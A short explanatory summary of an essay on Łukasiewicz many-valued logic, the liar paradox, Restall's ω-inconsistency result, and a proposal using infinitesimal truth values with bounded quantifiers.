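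*Infinitesimally False* uses Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth values range from 0 to 1 and "not S" has the value 1 minus that of S. The liar sentence gets ½, and S and "S is true" always have the same value. But Greg Restall showed in 1994 that adding such a truth predicate to arithmetic produces ω-inconsistency. His proof uses a form of "and" that adds up how far each sentence falls short of 1, so joining ten copies of a sentence with the value 0.99 gives 0.9. Let R be equivalent to "joining some number of copies of R in this way gives something false". If R has the value 1, every such conjunction also has the value 1, so R would have to be 0. If R is even slightly below 1, enough copies bring the value down to 0, so R would have to be 1.

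The essay proposes giving R a value infinitesimally below 1 and letting quantifiers range over an infinitely large but limited collection of numbers. R then has a consistent value, but limiting the quantifiers may change which numbers the theory is about. The essay leaves open whether the result is one theory that contains its own truth predicate or a series of theories, each able to express truth only for smaller ones. Such a series would be another version of Tarski's hierarchy.
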